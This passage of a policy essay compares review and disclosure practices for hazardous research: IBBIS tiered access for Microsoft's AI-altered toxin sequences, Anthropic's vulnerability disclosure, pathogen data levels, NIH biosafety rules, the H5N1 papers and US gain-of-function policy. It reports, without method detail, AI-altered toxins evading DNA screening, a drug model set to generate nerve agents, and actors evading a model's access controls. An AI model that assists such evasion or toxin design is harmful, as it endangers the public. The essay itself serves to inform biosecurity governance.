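The authors asked government agencies and biosecurity experts what to publish and got contradictory advice. Some thought nobody should ever share such information, because an engineered pandemic could kill so many people, while others thought it was necessary for building defences.

As a compromise, the authors sent *Science* a manuscript that left out the sensitive parts. According to The Tech, the journal rejected this first version because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since he wanted to keep the wrong people from reproducing it. Any lab that cuts details from a paper can expect the same conflict, because scientific reviewers will ask for the passages that hazard reviewers removed.

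Horvitz proposed giving those passages to a third party, and *Science* agreed. Researchers who want the passages apply to IBBIS with their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. As far as Microsoft knows, no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard before.

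To sort the material, the authors asked what a malicious reader could do with each item that the same reader could not do with public tools. They ended up with three restricted tiers:

- The altered protein sequences, which would save an attacker some work.
- The same sequences marked with whether the screening software had caught them, which would save quite a bit more.
- The complete code, which would spare the attacker from building the system at all.

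The paper could include everything else. Alexanian says the 2025 version contains a lot of information that the preprint had omitted, so the exercise led the authors to publish more. Researchers who had seen the data told her that the paper was more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology, which often contained little evidence.

IBBIS intends to approve most applicants unless it finds a reason not to. It gives anyone it refuses a list of reasons and a chance to reply. The arrangement also provides for releasing the material once the risk subsides and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund this permanently.

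IBBIS is not entirely independent, since Alexanian co-wrote the paper and Microsoft provided the money. A more serious weakness is that a dangerous applicant can have a genuine affiliation. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls" and that intent is difficult to determine. IBBIS can at least question each applicant individually, but after an approved user downloads the files, it has to rely largely on the agreement.

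### An earlier paper with nobody to warn

Three years before the *Science* paper, Fabio Urbina and colleagues published a comparable finding about chemistry in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). They worked with Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company whose AI model generated ideas for new medicines and normally avoided toxic molecules. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, they set the model to favor toxic molecules. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers did not make any of the molecules.

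They too sought advice before publishing, but they had fewer options than Microsoft. No company could install a patch that would make the finding harmless, so they had no defender to tell first and no obvious date to wait for before publishing. They could choose how much detail to print, but the useful warning for other chemists was that an ordinary drug-discovery model could do this, and a malicious reader would learn the same thing.

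### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Security researchers can usually report a flaw to the software's maker. Under coordinated disclosure, they do so privately and withhold the details until the maker has fixed the flaw or a deadline has passed. The deadline gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets a target of sharing a flaw's details after 90 days or when a fix is out, whichever comes first. Anthropic may allow 14 more days if the maintainer (the person or group that looks after the program) is making progress. If attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, the target drops to seven days. If a maintainer hasn't replied within 30 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and still publish on schedule.

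Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. A maintainer who repairs a flaw on day 60 therefore has until about day 105, but if a maintainer ignores every message, the details may become public on day 90. IBBIS has the opposite default, and its files stay restricted if nobody acts.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, described the model as strikingly capable at computer security. Anthropic also launched Project Glasswing, which uses the model to help secure critical software.

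Anthropic published its general findings at once, along with examples and advice for defenders. It held back the details of more than 99% of the flaws, explaining in the announcement that nobody had patched them yet. Attackers could still learn from the announcement what such a model can do, but defenders needed the same information to prepare.

### A ledger of secret findings

In April, readers had to take Anthropic's word for most of the flaws. The company has since offered a partial check by publishing a hash (a short code computed from the details) for each finding. Anyone who later receives the details can recompute the code and compare, but nobody can work out the flaw from the code alone.

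Each ledger entry becomes more detailed as the case progresses. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer about the flaw, the entry shows a code and a date. After the report, it also shows the discovery date and the flaw's severity, and when the disclosure period ends, it adds the affected software and the type of flaw. One limitation is that the commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the company computed the code.

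This method would suit AI research papers well. A lab could publish a paper's hash on the day it decides to withhold the paper. Outsiders could then count the withheld papers and later check that the lab had not rewritten them.

### More flaws than people can handle

Anthropic (2026) also publishes running totals for all its models, and these are large enough to strain the process. By 2 November 2026, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 1,862 of the reviewed flaws to maintainers and sent another 3,225 directly, without outside review. Roughly three-quarters of the possible flaws had been neither reviewed nor reported.

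Maintainers also have a backlog. Of the 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects, Anthropic knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. Many of the reports may be recent, and Anthropic may not have heard of every fix. But if it applied the 90-day rule rigidly, it could publish instructions for exploiting thousands of unpatched flaws.

Anthropic's rules allow it to avoid this. It can adjust a deadline in extenuating circumstances, and it tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. But the 90-day deadline protects users only after the maintainer hears about the flaw. A real flaw can sit in Anthropic's queue for months with no deadline, and somebody with a similar model might find it in the meantime.

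### Why a patch ends one hazard and not the other

After users install a fix, the details of a software flaw mainly interest engineers who want to avoid the same mistake. A toxin that works today will still work next year because the human body can't be updated the way software can.

The Microsoft study contained hazards of both kinds. The weakness in the screening software was an ordinary software flaw, and the patch made it much safer to discuss. If any of the altered toxin sequences work, they are as poisonous as they were before the patch, and a supplier that doesn't screen orders would not stop them. It was therefore right to publish the flaw and restrict the sequences. A 90-day deadline for releasing the sequences would make no sense, since nobody could use the 90 days to make them harmless.

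Software flaws also remain dangerous after the maintainer releases a patch, because users may not have installed it yet. Anthropic says Mythos Preview can turn known flaws that are not yet widely patched into working attacks. The 45-day wait may come to look short if attackers get models of similar ability. Biology has a barrier that software lacks, because a digital design harms nobody until somebody makes the protein or virus, which gives suppliers a chance to intervene.

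| Question | Microsoft's toxin study | Flaws found by Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| What raises the flag? | The authors' own concern that the results could help an attacker | Any likely security flaw |
| Who assesses first? | The authors and two DNA suppliers, then government contacts | Outside security firms, or the maintainer for direct reports |
| Who decides? | The authors and *Science* for the paper, an IBBIS committee for each request | Anthropic, under its own policy |
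| What happens if nobody acts? | The sensitive files stay restricted | Anthropic publishes at the deadline |
| How long does it take? | Almost two years for the paper | Usually 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix |

A reviewer of AI papers could start by asking what would make a paper safe to release and who can bring that about. If the paper describes a way around the safeguards of a company's own chatbot, it becomes safe to release once the company fixes the flaw. If the same method works on a model that people have already downloaded, the case is closer to the toxin sequences, and waiting will not help much. The reviewer then has to decide whether to share the method with vetted readers or publish it.

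### Five levels for biological data

IBBIS restricts data that already existed when its authors began to worry about it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, proposes deciding earlier and restricting a narrow set of pathogen data. Its companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), gives the details. More than 100 researchers had endorsed a general call to keep AI from helping to make bioweapons, but a smaller group developed the proposal's five levels.

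The levels depend on what an AI model could learn to do from the data, much as the labs' capability levels depend on what a model can do. The name comes from laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open |
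| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics move between species or avoid detection | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | How viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and medicines | Approval of the intended use, inside a secure computing system |
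| 4 | What makes viruses from pandemic-prone families more dangerous than the natural versions | Screening in advance, inside a more closely monitored system |

At the two highest levels, researchers would use their own software to analyse the data or train a model inside the secure system, and only results that passed a check could leave. This is stricter than the IBBIS arrangement, in which approved users receive the files.

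Some evidence suggests that training data matters this much. Developers of two biological models left out certain viral data, and the models then did worse on tasks about viruses. Some of the proposal's authors later retrained one of those models on viruses that infect people, and it recovered some of the missing ability. Leaving out data therefore offers little protection if others can download both the model and the omitted data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's authors, as saying that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data is risky, so developers have to guess.

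The lead scientist would classify a project before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool, and a local or regional committee would review the classification within a guaranteed time. A new Pathogen Data Board would set the rules and review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover privately funded work, unlike most American biosafety policy. The authors don't say how long the committee should have, or whether a scientist could go ahead if it missed the deadline.

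Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to leave little room for judgement. They criticise existing American policies for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen. But they define their own levels by what an AI system is "reasonably anticipated" to learn from the data. They expect the board to solve this by translating the definitions into lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. The levels would then be defined by outcomes but triggered by lists, which somebody would have to update as AI models learn more from less data.

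That could happen soon. The proposal assumes that the riskiest data comes from experiments measuring what a virus does, rather than from its genetic sequence. The authors acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone, and that the levels would have to change if this approach works generally.

The published definitions would also miss most of the Microsoft material, because all four restricted levels concern viruses and 62 of the study's 72 proteins were toxins. Altered ricin sequences would be at level 0, open to everyone, although IBBIS vets each person who asks for them. The levels would also cover only new data, because nobody can withdraw what is already online. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers it an open question how broad such controls should be, including whether they should go beyond data on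 human pathogens.

A broader list would make mistakes more harmful in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that the system might have restricted much of the early research on how mutations affected the virus's ability to enter cells and evade antibodies. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. That would help once officials agreed that an outbreak was significant, but the proposal sets no deadline for that decision, and in January 2020 researchers needed the data within days.

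## Biosafety committees and the 2026 United States rules on high-risk biology

The pathogen data levels are still a proposal, but American biologists have sorted their experiments into tiers for nearly 50 years. In the 1970s the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. An institution that takes NIH money for such work must follow the guidelines in all its laboratories and run an institutional biosafety committee. The committee must have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the local community.

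The committees mostly assess the risk of accidents, such as a modified organism infecting a laboratory worker or escaping, and the precautions that would prevent them. They rarely have to consider what a reader could do with the results. Their tiers are still the best public model for triage, because a researcher can look up a planned experiment and learn who has to approve it and whether work can start before they do.

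### Six classes of experiment

In the current edition of its guidelines, NIH (2024) uses six classes, which take their names from the sections of the document.

| Class | Typical experiment | Who must agree | When work can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| III-A | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug, if it does not naturally acquire that resistance and doctors, vets or farmers might lose control of a disease | The NIH Director and the local committee | After both approve |
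| III-B | Cloning the gene for an extremely strong toxin | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the local committee | After both approve |
| III-C | Putting recombinant or synthetic genetic material into human participants | The local committee | After it approves |
| III-D | Modifying microbes that cause disease, or growing more than ten litres of a modified organism | The local committee | After it approves |
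| III-E | Working with no more than two-thirds of the genome of a virus that infects animals or plants | Nobody in advance; the committee receives notice and reviews the work later | Immediately |
| III-F | Working with DNA that is outside any cell or virus and that nobody has altered to enter one | Nobody | Immediately |

The rule in III-B applies to a toxin if less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight is enough to kill half of the test animals. For a 70-kilogram adult, that threshold would be 7 millionths of a gram, assuming people are as sensitive as the animals. Because the threshold is a number, two reviewers with the same data will reach the same answer, which is much harder to achieve with words like "significant".

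Section III-A is closer to an outcome-based trigger, since somebody has to judge whether the drug resistance could make a disease harder to control. NIH can use a vaguer test there because very few experiments come close to meeting it, and the NIH Director decides only after public comment.

III-E is the most useful class for designing a review of papers. The researcher files a registration document on the day the work begins, and the committee reads it afterwards and can still ask for changes. Harmless projects are not delayed, and the committee has a record of them. Experiments that don't fit the descriptions of the other classes also go into III-E. By contrast, at a company that relies on a list of sensitive topics, a paper on an unlisted topic gets no extra reader.

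The catch-all rests on the assumption that unforeseen experiments are usually mild, and a surprising one could be well under way before the committee read about it. Accepting that risk is reasonable for laboratory work, which the committee can stop, but less so for papers, which nobody can recall after release.

NIH also has rules for experiments that fit two classes. An experiment that fits III-A, III-B or III-C stays in that class even if it also fits another, so nobody can use an exemption to avoid review of a very strong toxin. An experiment that fits both III-D and III-F is exempt.

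Once the Director has approved a III-A experiment, NIH also moves later experiments of the same kind down a tier to III-B, where its Office of Science Policy handles them. Google kept its precedents private, but NIH wrote the effect of precedent into its classes, so researchers can see in advance that a second case will get an easier review than the first.

The researcher classifies the work first, and the committee checks the classification. This is also self-assessment, but it differs from the questionnaire in an AI lab in two ways. The researcher gains less by choosing a low class, because a III-D classification normally delays the work but doesn't threaten publication, and the institution can lose its funding for breaking the rules.

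Institutions must also report problems. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells researchers to report accidental needlesticks, escaped animals and spills of high-risk material outside a safety cabinet, among other things. Significant problems must be reported to NIH within 30 days, and the worst exposures immediately. NIH can learn from these reports that a class is too lenient. None of the AI companies has described a way to find out whether a paper it cleared later helped an attacker.

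The scheme dates back at least to the 1994 edition (Federal Register, 1994), which had a separate class, III-D, for experiments that needed only notice, followed by III-E for exempt experiments. By the time of NIH's *Notice Pertinent to the April 2002 Revisions* (2002), these classes had their present labels, III-E and III-F.

### What NIH proposed in August 2026

The guidelines apply to recombinant and synthetic genetic material because the technique was new when they were written in the 1970s. A laboratory that grows a dangerous but unmodified bacterium is therefore outside them, although other rules may apply. A trigger based on a technique becomes less useful as the technique becomes common. AI labs could easily repeat this mistake with a rule about frontier models, since this year's frontier model will be unremarkable in a few years.

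On 19 August 2026 NIH published a draft policy to replace the guidelines. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would cover all laboratory research with biohazards that may threaten human health. It would add natural microbes that cause disease in people, as well as toxins and prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease. It would no longer cover genetically modified plants. The policy would apply to every relevant project at an institution that receives any NIH money, including projects NIH does not fund.

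The draft would also change who reviews what. In a table of the main changes, NIH (2026) lists several that shift work downwards:

- One committee member, or a few, could approve certain low-risk experiments for the whole committee. The guidelines forbid this today. The list includes work with well-characterised cell lines, and with natural microbes in risk group 2 (NIH's four risk groups run from microbes that don't make healthy adults ill to ones that cause deadly diseases with no usual treatment).
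- Local committees could allow a laboratory to relax its precautions for microbes in risk group 2. At present NIH must approve every such request.
- For risk groups 3 and 4, NIH would decide the first request, and local committees could then approve later requests for the same microbe.
- Institutions would handle minor accidents themselves, such as an animal bite that needs only first aid. NIH would still receive reports of infections, releases that could affect the community, and any incident in the two most secure kinds of laboratory.

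The third change repeats the III-B idea, in which the senior body decides a new question once and the junior body applies the answer to later cases. This works only if the later cases are like the first, and a local committee may be too quick to see a resemblance when the applicant is a keen colleague.

To offset some of this delegation, NIH would require institutions to post every incident report on a public website, including those that no longer go to NIH. Institutions already have to post the minutes of committee meetings held since June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. They would also sign an assurance that they follow the policy, and NIH would have to approve that assurance every four years.

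NIH asked for comments on whether risk groups are still a good starting point for judging an experiment when scientists are modifying the microbe. A risk group describes the microbe before the modification, but the hazard depends on what the experiment does to it. Using a model's capability level to judge a paper has the same problem.

The comment period closed on 19 October. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed the draft as under consideration. NIH plans to give institutions six months between publishing the final policy and putting it into effect, so even if the final version came out in December 2026, the six classes would remain in force until at least June 2027.

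### The bird flu papers

None of the classes specified what to do with a dangerous result. Top US officials faced that question in 2011, over two papers on H5N1 bird flu. H5N1 rarely passes from one person to another, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had helped fund both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

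The government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details that would let somebody repeat the work. It also recommended that the government find a way to give the full papers to people who needed them.

The board could not stop publication. The editors waited anyway, but they wanted to know how public health researchers would get the missing details. The government had no system for vetting those researchers, and export controls and freedom of information law made one difficult to set up. In January 2012 leading flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of experiment. In February a meeting of experts at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full, after a delay.

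On 30 March 2012 the board reversed its position after reading revised manuscripts and hearing new evidence. Fouchier had made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air did not die. The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, six months after the board had asked for redaction.

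One member, Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. He may have been right about the agenda, but the board also had better information in March than in December. The reversal is hard to interpret because redaction had meanwhile turned out to be impractical. Some members may have voted for publication because they thought the papers were safe, and others because nobody could make redaction work.

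A reviewer who recommends partial release needs to know beforehand who will keep the withheld material. Otherwise partial release is abandoned under pressure, as it was in 2012, and the only options left are full release or none. Microsoft researchers avoided this problem in 2025 by arranging for IBBIS to hold the sensitive files.

The 12 to 6 vote also raises the question of how a top tier should count dissent. Six members, a third of the board, thought a paper about a possible pandemic virus should not appear in that form. Under the unanimity rule that Google's cloud committee used, their objections would have sent the case to a higher body, but the board was already the highest expert body. The government accepted the majority's advice in April, and the paper was published. A supermajority rule would have stopped the paper only if the board had also had the power to block publication.

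### From lists of agents to outcomes

The government issued its first policy on overseeing such research on 29 March 2012, a day before the vote. Federal agencies had to look for projects that involved one of 15 listed microbes and toxins and one of seven listed effects, such as making a disease easier to transmit. A 2014 policy gave universities a similar duty. Later that year the government stopped funding certain experiments with flu and two other viruses. It lifted that pause in 2017, when it issued guidance for reviewing work on potential pandemic pathogens.

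The 2024 *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* replaced all three documents. It kept the double test for its first category of research. According to Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy*, researchers had to notify the funding agency if a project used an agent on one list and they could reasonably anticipate an outcome on the other. A second category covered more dangerous work with pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

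NIH's *News & Announcements* gave 6 May 2025 as the date this policy would take effect. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and suspended funding for some research in the meantime.

The replacement is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026. It deals with gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and calls the worst of it "dangerous gain-of-function research". Such research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

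1. The agent becomes more harmful. This includes creating mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror-image versions of the molecules of ordinary life.
2. It disrupts a useful immune response or the effect of a vaccine.
3. It resists drugs or other treatments, or becomes harder to detect.
4. It becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread.
5. It infects different species or tissues.
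6. People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
7. An eradicated or extinct agent exists again.

In addition to one of these outcomes, the work must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an epidemic that overwhelms hospitals or large losses in agriculture. The government's definition of such consequences includes information hazards, so in principle a project could qualify because of what people could learn from its results.

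The policy drops the list of microbes but keeps a list of seven outcomes, so the government's description of the change as a shift from lists to risk is only partly true. Researchers working on a virus that was never listed must now check their work against the outcomes too. Most of the outcomes appeared in an American report of 2004, according to the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who supports the policy. The policy widens them slightly. Outcome 6, for example, mentioned only human populations in NIH's *Implementation Update* of May 2025, and now includes animals and plants.

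Under the old test, the first gate let most biologists answer no within a minute. Now that it is gone, an institution that receives federal money for life sciences must evaluate all its proposed and ongoing work in the field against the definitions. Many ordinary experiments change which cells a virus can infect, so whether an experiment meets the definitions depends almost entirely on the second condition, about consequences for society.

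### Prohibited and potentially dangerous work

The government will not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. After an independent review, it may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the outcomes.

Under the policy, a project has the potential for an outcome if relevant experts would think the outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes they consider technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. The prohibited category starts at a "substantial risk", which the policy does not define.

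Suppose a team wants to grow a bird virus in mammalian cells to see which mutations help it adapt, and experts put the chance of a more transmissible virus at 10%. That chance is surely non-trivial, but readers may disagree about whether it is substantial, which determines whether the experiment is reviewed or banned. With a numerical threshold, experts would still argue about the 10% estimate, but they would be arguing about the experiment rather than the meaning of "substantial".

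Other passages are muddled too. Federally funded scientists must halt a project if it "has the potential to meet" the definition of potential dangerous gain-of-function research, so the test includes the word "potential" twice. A project's risk-reduction plan must ensure that no prohibited research takes place, which makes sense. But the definition of the plan also says it is not a way to allow potentially dangerous work, even though such work may go ahead after review.

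Scientists complained about the wording within days. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying that the possible ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University suspects that the government wants to discourage research on infectious diseases in general. The American Society for Microbiology called the distinction between the two categories "ambiguous as written". Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports concern that the limits could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks.

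Wain-Hobson rejects most of this. He sees no reason why NIH, which pays for research on infectious diseases, would want to discourage it. He also likes the grey zone, because no list can anticipate everything biologists will try and somebody still has to think about each case. That is a fair defence of having a middle category, but it doesn't answer Lipsitch's point that nobody can yet tell which experiments belong in it.

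### From the researcher to the independent body

A proposal under the new policy passes through four sets of hands, and each of them has to put something in writing.

The researcher decides whether the project meets either definition and attests to that decision. If the project might meet one, the researcher and the institution's review entity write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before applying for funding. The entity has at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the project. The institution also appoints a contact person, who certifies that every application is accurate.

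The funding agency then checks the attestations on proposals it may fund and looks for dangerous work that the researcher missed. For a potentially dangerous project, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, and sends both to a single independent body that reviews such projects for the whole government. The body includes officials and experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. It should make its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable". The agency decides whether to fund the project, but may do so only if the body has found that the work falls outside the prohibited category.

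The independent body in the top tier reads a full account of benefits and risks, but its task is only to confirm a classification. An experiment with a substantial risk is not supposed to get an exception for a huge benefit, although a footnote in the policy says that a contribution to medical countermeasures should be weighed against the possible harm. The footnote is part of the definition, so a generous reviewer could use it to change a project's classification.

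Agency heads can request a faster review, within 30 days, during a declared public health or agricultural emergency or when the work is critical to national security. The deadline improves on the outbreak exception of Bloomfield and colleagues, which had none, but in an emergency the 30 days cannot start until someone declares the emergency.

If a funded project already under way may have crossed into the prohibited category, the researcher must stop at once and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. Few of the AI procedures have a similar rule, although unexpected results are common in AI research too.

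To check on researchers who answer no, the independent body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year. A researcher who wrongly answered no on one proposal a year for three years would face at most a 58% chance of being audited at least once. At an AI lab that audits none of its authors' negative answers, the chance is zero. Penalties under the policy can include the loss of current funding and, for up to five years, ineligibility for federal life sciences money, and they can apply to an institution or a researcher.

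Heavy penalties and vague definitions encourage researchers to answer yes when in doubt, because a mistaken yes loses them a few months and a mistaken no can lose them a career's funding. Harmless projects could then take up much of the single review body's time. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq advises institutions to have "defensible procedures" for telling the two categories apart, and the easiest procedure to defend is to send every project up for review.

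### Work that stays on a computer

The 2026 policy does not prohibit research done entirely on a computer, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. If a proposal includes making the designed agent in a laboratory, the policy applies in full. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration chose to monitor AI in biology instead of withholding money from it. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to follow developments, but the policy gives the group no deadline and no power to stop a project.

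Microsoft's study of altered toxins would have been permitted because nobody made the proteins. If a federally funded team now proposed to make a few of them to test whether they were still poisonous, it would have to consider the third outcome, which includes helping an agent "evade detection methodologies". The phrase probably refers to medical and environmental tests. The agencies will have to clarify whether it also covers the software that screens DNA orders.

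The line between physical and computational work makes sense if the physical step is the dangerous one, and it is easy for a funder to see. But once a design is published, someone who has never applied for a federal grant can build it. The computational half of a project may be harmless when only its authors use it but quite hazardous as a paper, and the policy hardly regulates that half.

The 2026 rules have only a short passage on publication. Authors must describe their precautions and review status if a journal asks. The government suggests that journals consider a stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous work. A project's risk-reduction plan can also include warning the publisher before submission. So 14 years after the bird flu papers, the decision about a finished manuscript in the United States still rests mainly with the editors.

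### Waiting for the agencies

Researchers cannot apply the policy until the agencies explain it, and the policy sets two different deadlines for that explanation. One section gives the agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. The independent body was due by 18 October 2026, and institutions have until January 2027 to set up their review entities.

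In mid-November, Harvard's list still showed NIH's own requirements as pending. Until NIH issues them, it is keeping on hold all the projects it identified in 2025 as potentially dangerous. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) set out the suspensions in June of that year, so by November some teams had been waiting about 17 months.

The default here is to hold, as it is for the files at IBBIS. Unlike a software company facing a disclosure deadline, an agency loses nothing when its guidance is late, but a laboratory waiting for it may lose staff. Any organisation that holds papers by default should consider who the delay harms. Automatically passing a paper to a more senior reviewer after a missed deadline would be a fairly easy correction.

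| Question | NIH Guidelines | Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raises the flag? | The class of the experiment | Concern that somebody could copy two finished experiments | A possible link to one of seven outcomes |
| Who assesses first? | The researcher, then the local committee | The federal advisory board | The researcher, then the institution's review entity |
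| Who decides? | The local committee or NIH, depending on the class | The journals, after advice from the government | The funding agency, after the independent body's review |
| What happens if nobody acts? | III-A to III-D wait; III-E and III-F go ahead | The journals could publish | The project gets no federal money |
| How long does it take? | No deadline for the committee | Six months from the call for redaction to the second paper | 90 days where practicable, 30 in urgent cases |

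### Where the comparison with AI papers fails

Biosafety committees mostly decide before an experiment begins. Refusing a plan prevents the result, and a committee can often avoid refusing by asking for a safer laboratory or a weaker strain. A reviewer of AI papers usually sees a result that several colleagues already know, and managed access is the closest equivalent to a safer laboratory. When biology's oversight system had to deal with finished papers in 2011, it predictably did badly, making an unworkable recommendation and then reversing it.

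AI labs could review projects earlier, as Conjecture does when it labels them at the start, but this would be harder than in biology. Growing a dangerous virus takes a special building and months of preparation, so prior approval adds little delay. Many AI experiments take an afternoon, and researchers often change their plans several times a week. A committee that had to approve each experiment would either stop the work or approve proposals without reading them.

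Biologists also have better measurements than AI reviewers do. Doctors and vets have observed the listed diseases for generations, and laboratories can measure a toxin's lethal dose. Nobody has a comparable scale for how much a paper on training methods or software flaws would help a malicious reader.

The largest difference between biology and AI is who funds the research. NIH can make a rule a condition of its grants, and under its draft policy an institution that takes any NIH funding would have to follow the same rule in its privately funded biohazard work. The companies that build frontier models fund their own research. Even in biology, the U.S. government concedes that it would need new legislation to stop dangerous work everywhere, and it only encourages institutions without federal funds to adopt equivalent procedures.

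Inside a company, computing time works somewhat like a grant, because large AI experiments need a lot of it and somebody decides who gets it. A lab could require a written hazard assessment before approving a large allocation, and withdraw the allocation from a team that answered falsely. The lab would still need to review small experiments when they were finished, since this requirement would miss them, and they include the work behind some of the attack papers that worry security reviewers most.

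## Defence research review

The United States Department of Defense also controls research through its funding. Before a project starts, an official decides whether it counts as fundamental research. If it does, the researchers can normally publish without asking their sponsor. Otherwise, they may need written permission for each paper, and some papers then go to a security review office at the Pentagon.

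Conjecture also labels its projects at the start, but its own staff choose the labels, whereas the customer chooses the label for a defence contractor's project. The department's rules are public, unlike Google's, but they contain little information about how long papers actually wait. Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War, and its newer documents use that name.

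### Directive 189

President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet bloc was getting advanced technology from American research. The directive defines fundamental research as basic or applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development because their owners usually keep the results to themselves.

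An agency that wants to control the results of fundamental research has to classify them. It should decide whether to do so before it awards funding, and check again from time to time. If it leaves the work unclassified, it cannot restrict publication unless a statute allows it. This is partly why the government could only recommend cuts to the two bird flu papers in 2011.

The definition of fundamental research depends on what a field ordinarily publishes, which can change. Leading AI companies publish much less about how they train models than they did a few years ago. If that continues, an official could argue that people no longer ordinarily publish such research, so a university's work on training methods is not fundamental. The official would not have to show that the work was dangerous.

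Two department memoranda, from June 2008 and May 2010, give more mechanical rules for deciding whether research is fundamental. Research counts as fundamental if the department's basic research budget funds it, whoever does the work. Applied research also counts if a university does it on campus. In rare cases an applied project can lose this status, for example if its results would probably reveal how well a military system performs.

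An official can check a budget line and an address in a few minutes, but neither is a good guide to how hazardous the results might be.

### The disclosure clause

Other projects usually come under standard contract clause 252.204-7000 in the department's purchasing rules. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, issued in June 2026, includes the current text. The contracting officer, who awards and manages the contract, adds the clause if the contractor will see or produce unclassified information that "may be sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public".

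The threshold for including the disclosure clause in a contract is low, and the clause is broad. The contractor may not give outsiders any unclassified information about any part of the contract or a related programme unless the contracting officer has approved the release in writing, the information was already public, or the project is fundamental research.

The fundamental research exception applies only if the officer makes the determination in writing, after the department has negotiated the project's scope with the contractor and whoever will do the research. The project must also involve no "covered defense information", a category of sensitive but unclassified material that includes technical data with military or space uses.

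The Department of Defense (2013) finalised its contract changes on fundamental research 28 years after the White House issued Directive 189. It had proposed them in June 2011 as part of a larger rule on protecting unclassified information, then separated them out because they were unrelated to protecting computer systems. Until the standard contract reflected the White House policy, universities depended on officers who knew the policy and applied it. A lab that adopts a fast lane for harmless papers should therefore put it in whatever document its reviewers use.

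### One AI project, two rules

DARPA, the department's agency for ambitious long-term research, funds a lot of work on AI. Its solicitations commonly ask bidders whether they consider their research fundamental. The government then decides, and its decision can differ between members of the same team.

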